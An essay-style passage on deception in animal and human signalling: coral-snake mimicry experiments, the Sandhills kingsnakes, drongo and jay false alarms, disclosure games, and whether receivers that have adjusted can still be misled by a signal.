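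For *Mimicry on the edge*, Harper and Pfennig (2007) put out 300 Plasticine snakes in North Carolina and 300 in Florida. In each state, a third closely matched a coral snake, a third were poorer matches with more red and less black, and a third were plain brown. After four weeks, they counted the replicas with carnivores' tooth marks. In North Carolina, predators had attacked 21. On average, good mimics received 12.5% of the attacks at a site, compared with the third expected by chance. Poor mimics received 41% and brown snakes 47%, neither of which differed reliably from chance. In Florida, predators attacked good and poor mimics equally often, but there were only nine attacks, too few for a proper test.

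Kikuchi and Pfennig repeated the comparison with a camouflaged pattern, a mimetic one and one halfway between. They recovered 748 replicas, 104 of which predators had attacked. The halfway pattern attracted more attacks than the other two in North Carolina (p = 0.05), but not in Florida.

These results suggest that predators take more risks with doubtful cases where coral snakes are rare, as adjusted predators should. But they don't show that predators discount the bands themselves. Good mimics still had protection in North Carolina, where kingsnakes outnumber coral snakes. We can't tell from the tooth marks whether the predators' caution is the best response to such a deadly model or a habit left over from a time when coral snakes were more common.

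An experiment with butterflies has a similar limitation. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, compared attacks by birds on paper copies of a butterfly that is probably toxic, its palatable mimic and an unrelated palatable species. They put out 500 copies of each in Costa Rica and another 500 in Ecuador:

| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
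|---|---|---|
| Models recorded for each mimic | 1.6 | 84 |
| Copies of the model attacked | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Copies of the mimic attacked | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Copies of the unrelated species attacked | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Where mimics were common, they had no protection. However, the Costa Rican birds could tell the two species apart, probably by a slight difference in the white of the wings, and they kept sparing the model, so they weren't discounting a shared signal. The objection concerns receivers who can't tell honest senders from dishonest ones. Birds that learn to tell them apart have adjusted in a different way, which ends the deception under any definition. The comparison between countries is also uncertain because attacks in Ecuador were rare and the two sites may have different birds.

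### Kingsnakes without coral snakes

Coral snakes were always rare in the Sandhills of North Carolina, and they have apparently disappeared. Nobody has collected one there since 1960. The kingsnakes that mimic them are still common. With no coral snakes left to avoid, predators should eventually start eating banded snakes, and the kingsnakes' resemblance to coral snakes should decay.

Akcali and Pfennig (2014), in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, tested this with museum specimens. They measured how much of each snake's back was red and how much was black, combined the two figures into one score, and compared 27 kingsnakes collected from the 1970s to the 2010s with the only five coral snakes known from the area. The kingsnakes had become more like coral snakes (p = 0.014), and the year of collection accounted for about 22% of the variation in resemblance. According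 to Scientific American's *Snakes Mimic Extinct Species*, kingsnakes from the 1970s tended to have larger black bands, while in recent ones the red and black bands are closer in size.

Akcali and Pfennig also looked for other explanations, such as a change in the light where the snakes live. They found no significant trend in 23 kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral snakes are still common, or in 82 corn snakes from the Sandhills, which are red and black but don't mimic anything. Their explanation is that few generations of predators have passed since 1960. Before then, a predator that mistook a coral snake for a kingsnake might die, while one that made the opposite mistake only missed a meal. Selection therefore left predators that avoid anything closely resembling a coral snake, and their avoidance still favours the best mimics. Akcali and Pfennig expect the mimicry to break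 down eventually.

This is the best evidence here that receivers can go decades without adjusting, but it is indirect. Akcali and Pfennig measured only the snakes. For the predators' behaviour, they rely on the two experiments with replicas, which they say describe this population. They also had too few kingsnakes from before 1960 to tell whether the trend had already begun, and they allow that a few coral snakes may survive unseen. If attacking a coral snake harms a predator as much as missing a thousand meals, avoiding banded snakes is still the best response as long as more than one in 1,001 of them is a coral snake, and so few could easily be absent from museum records.

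### What the bands indicate once the coral snakes are gone

*Problems for Predictive Information* uses the Sandhills against theories on which a signal's content depends on what it is correlated with. It starts from an imaginary area where 25% of all snakes are venomous, but 80% of banded ones are. To see what happens as coral snakes die out, suppose the area always has 70 plain harmless snakes and five venomous snakes of other kinds, while the numbers of banded snakes change:

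| Coral snakes | Kingsnakes | Venomous, of all snakes | Venomous, of banded snakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 20 | 5.3% | 0% |

In the first row, a kingsnake's bands raise the probability that it is venomous from 25% to 80%, which is misinformation by Skyrms's test. In the last row, they lower that probability to zero. The kingsnake is harmless, so its bands now carry only true information, yet predators still leave it alone. In the middle row, the only remaining coral snake's bands make it less likely to be venomous than a snake picked at random, so the only honest sender is also the only one carrying misinformation.

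The philosopher Andrea Scarantino's account adds the receiver's background knowledge, k. A signal X carries information about Y if

P(Y given X and k) ≠ P(Y given k)

"Knowledge" here can be just a disposition to act, as long as it fits the actual probabilities. The Sandhills predators' disposition no longer fits them, so on this account the bands carry no information for them, true or false. The bands don't carry misinformation on either account, although the predators are still fooled.

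*Problems for Predictive Information* considers three responses. One is to stop requiring signals to carry this kind of information, and define them by what they are designed to make receivers do. Another is to replace the receiver's knowledge with beliefs, which can be false. But then a storm would carry information about Poseidon's anger to a sailor who believed in Poseidon, even though the storm had nothing to do with Poseidon. The third is to accept the result. This means saying either that the bands are no longer a signal, which seems arbitrary when so little else has changed, or that predators misread them, which gives up the theory's explanation of why mimicry is deceptive.

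The Poseidon example is a problem for the view that information literally passes from sender to receiver. It matters less for a theory of deception, because the error can be in the receiver. If we describe the predators' expectations by how they are disposed to act, the bands mislead them, because the predators treat a banded snake as probably venomous when it is certainly harmless.

The objection is about receivers that have adjusted, and the predators in the Sandhills have not, so the case is no counterexample. But it rules out stating the objection in terms of the frequencies in a receiver's surroundings instead of the receiver's beliefs. On that version, the kingsnakes would no longer count as misleading anyone once the coral snakes went extinct, even though no predator had adjusted.

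The first row of the table also raises a problem for the objection, however fast predators adjust. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* suggests that harmless snakes with a venomous snake's colours are a simpler case of deception than the firefly. When a perfectly calibrated predator sees a kingsnake's bands, its probability that the snake is harmless still falls from 75% to 20%, even though the snake is harmless.

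A defender could separate banded harmless snakes from plain ones. The bands would then raise the probability of a kingsnake from 5% to 20% without changing the odds between kingsnakes and coral snakes, just as the flash does with predators and mates. But if a kingsnake is as good a meal as any other harmless snake, they belong to the same state, under the rule that two states differ only if the receiver's payoffs do. The kingsnake then misleads even a predator that already discounts the bands. The firefly's three states remain separate under the same rule, so the kingsnake is the harder case for the objection.

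### False alarms

Receivers that survive being fooled can adjust within a lifetime. Fork-tailed drongos, birds of the Kalahari, give real alarms when they see predators, but also give false ones to scare other animals away from food, which they then steal. Graber reports in Scientific American that researchers followed 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours and saw almost 700 attempted thefts. Stolen food made up nearly a quarter of the drongos' diet. In an earlier study, about half of the thefts involved a false alarm, according to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*.

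*Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports that animals respond less to a false alarm when they hear it repeatedly, but keep responding if the call changes. Drongos, which can imitate the alarms of many other species, take advantage of this by switching to a different alarm when they try to rob the same species again. Their victims do learn to discount particular calls, but at any given time the drongo may be using one they haven't yet learned to discount.

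However, a victim that keeps responding may not be making a mistake. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes pied babblers as better protected against predators because they listen to drongos, even though they also put up with false alarms. If missing a real warning harms a babbler far more than losing a meal, fleeing from every new call could be the best response to drongos as a whole. Habituation experiments show that listeners can learn from false alarms, but they don't show whether listeners still trust the calls too much.

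Siberian jays come closer to a complete test, because we have some idea of how often their calls are false. The jays live in groups that defend a territory, and have a special call for a perched hawk. Neighbours looking for food sometimes give this call when there is no hawk. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded hawk calls to breeding jays that were feeding alone. These are the average times before a jay left the food and before it came back:

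| Caller | Left after | Returned after |
|---|---|---|
| No call played | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Stranger, same experiment | 9 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger, same experiment | 15 seconds | 132 seconds |

The jays fled at once from the calls of birds they had once lived with, even two to five years later. They reacted much less to the calls of neighbours, and just as little to those of strangers from at least six kilometres away, which had never had a chance to deceive them. So the jays seem to discount calls from any bird they haven't lived with, rather than keep track of which birds have deceived them.

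The jays have clearly adjusted in the right direction by discounting their neighbours' calls, but they may discount them too much. Cunha and Griesser observed deceptive calls about every fifth day, but jays met a perched hawk only about once in eight and a half months. That is roughly fifty false calls for each hawk, so perhaps one neighbour's call in fifty is true. By the formula above, staying put is then best only if fleeing does more than about a fiftieth of the harm of ignoring a real call. A jay that flees loses a few minutes of feeding, while one that ignores a real call could die, though it usually won't. Cunha and Griesser say that the harm from ignoring such calls is not negligible.

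The birds also make exceptions. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with young birds fled immediately from strangers' calls, perhaps because the young learn what the call means by watching the breeders. This may be why neighbours still find it worthwhile to give false calls.

Receivers can also respond weakly for reasons unrelated to deception. Capuchin monkeys that give false alarms near feeding platforms often fail to scare others away, because listeners flee less often from alarms they hear while competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, recorded false and genuine alarms and played them back when the monkeys weren't competing. The monkeys reacted to both equally often, so their weaker response during feeding probably depends on the situation, not the sound. But they might pay less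 attention to every kind of call when competing for bananas, so Wheeler and Hammerschmidt leave open whether the monkeys are responding to deception at all. By contrast, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that both false alarms and responses to alarms were most frequent when competition was high.

### People in the laboratory

In experiments with people, researchers can set the payoffs and count how often each message is true, so they can calculate the best response exactly. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), the economists Cai and Wang had people play a version of the biased-adviser game. Advisers revealed more, and receivers relied on the advice more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

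Trusting senders more than the equilibrium predicts doesn't prove that these receivers were gullible or had failed to adjust. An adjusted receiver responds to what senders actually do, and these senders were more honest than the theory predicts, so some extra trust was justified.

Jin, Luca and Martin give better evidence of such a failure in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their game, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver tries to guess the number, and the sender wants a high guess. In theory, hardly anyone should stay silent. A sender with a 5 reveals it, so silence means 4 or less, which gives a sender with a 4 a reason to reveal it too, and so on down to 1. In the experiment, senders often hid low numbers, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

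These receivers had not adjusted, but silence did not necessarily mislead them. Suppose senders hide only 1s and 2s, in equal numbers, so the right guess after silence is 1.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 is too trusting, but he would have guessed 3 before learning whether the sender would disclose the number. If the number is 1, silence has still brought his guess closer to the truth, so the sender has withheld information without misleading him.

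Games like these show that people can keep discounting too little even when the rules are simple, and that feedback helps. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing, and the mixture of senders may change before anyone has learned it. Another commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* thinks human communication is far from equilibrium most of the time. If so, people may be moving towards the state the objection describes but seldom reach it.

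### When the receiver has nothing to change

Fallis and Lewis describe a case where the sender's strategy is still changing but the receiver's response is the best one throughout. It is System 3.2, in which some amphibious females have begun to use the terrestrial females' signal. The payoffs are as follows, with the female's first:

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
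| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The three kinds are equally common. Everyone would gain if amphibious females had a signal of their own, but there are only two signals. The male answers signal 1 with dry land and signal 2 with the beach. When a share x of amphibious females send signal 1, they therefore average 2 + 3x, and under the replicator dynamics x grows at the rate

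x × [5 − (2 + 3x)] = 3x(1 − x)

Here is what happens to the males as the habit spreads:

| Amphibious females sending signal 1 | Probability of "amphibious" after signal 1 | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.3 |
| Two in seven (System 3.2) | 2/9 | 7.1 |
| Half | 1/3 | 7.0 |
| All | 1/2 | 6.7 |

The male can never do better by changing his response. After signal 1, his average payoff is 10 ÷ (1 + x) on dry land and 10x ÷ (1 + x) in water, and the two are equal only when x reaches 1. After signal 2, the beach is always best. His payoff falls because the senders have changed.

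Even if the receiver is perfectly calibrated at every stage, signal 1 from an amphibious female misleads him for much of the process. It stops misleading him once half of the amphibious females send it by the logarithmic rule, or about 73% by the Brier rule. So in a population far from equilibrium, a receiver can have the right odds and choose the best response, and a signal can still move his beliefs farther from the truth.

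Fallis and Lewis say that the male may not realise at first that some amphibious females are using signal 1, but he wouldn't change his behaviour if he did. A biologist would therefore see him behave the same way throughout.

To learn whether the signal misleads a calibrated male, the biologist would have to count how many amphibious females send it. With fireflies too, the biologist would learn more by counting the hungry *Photuris* females that answer than by watching males fly towards flashes.
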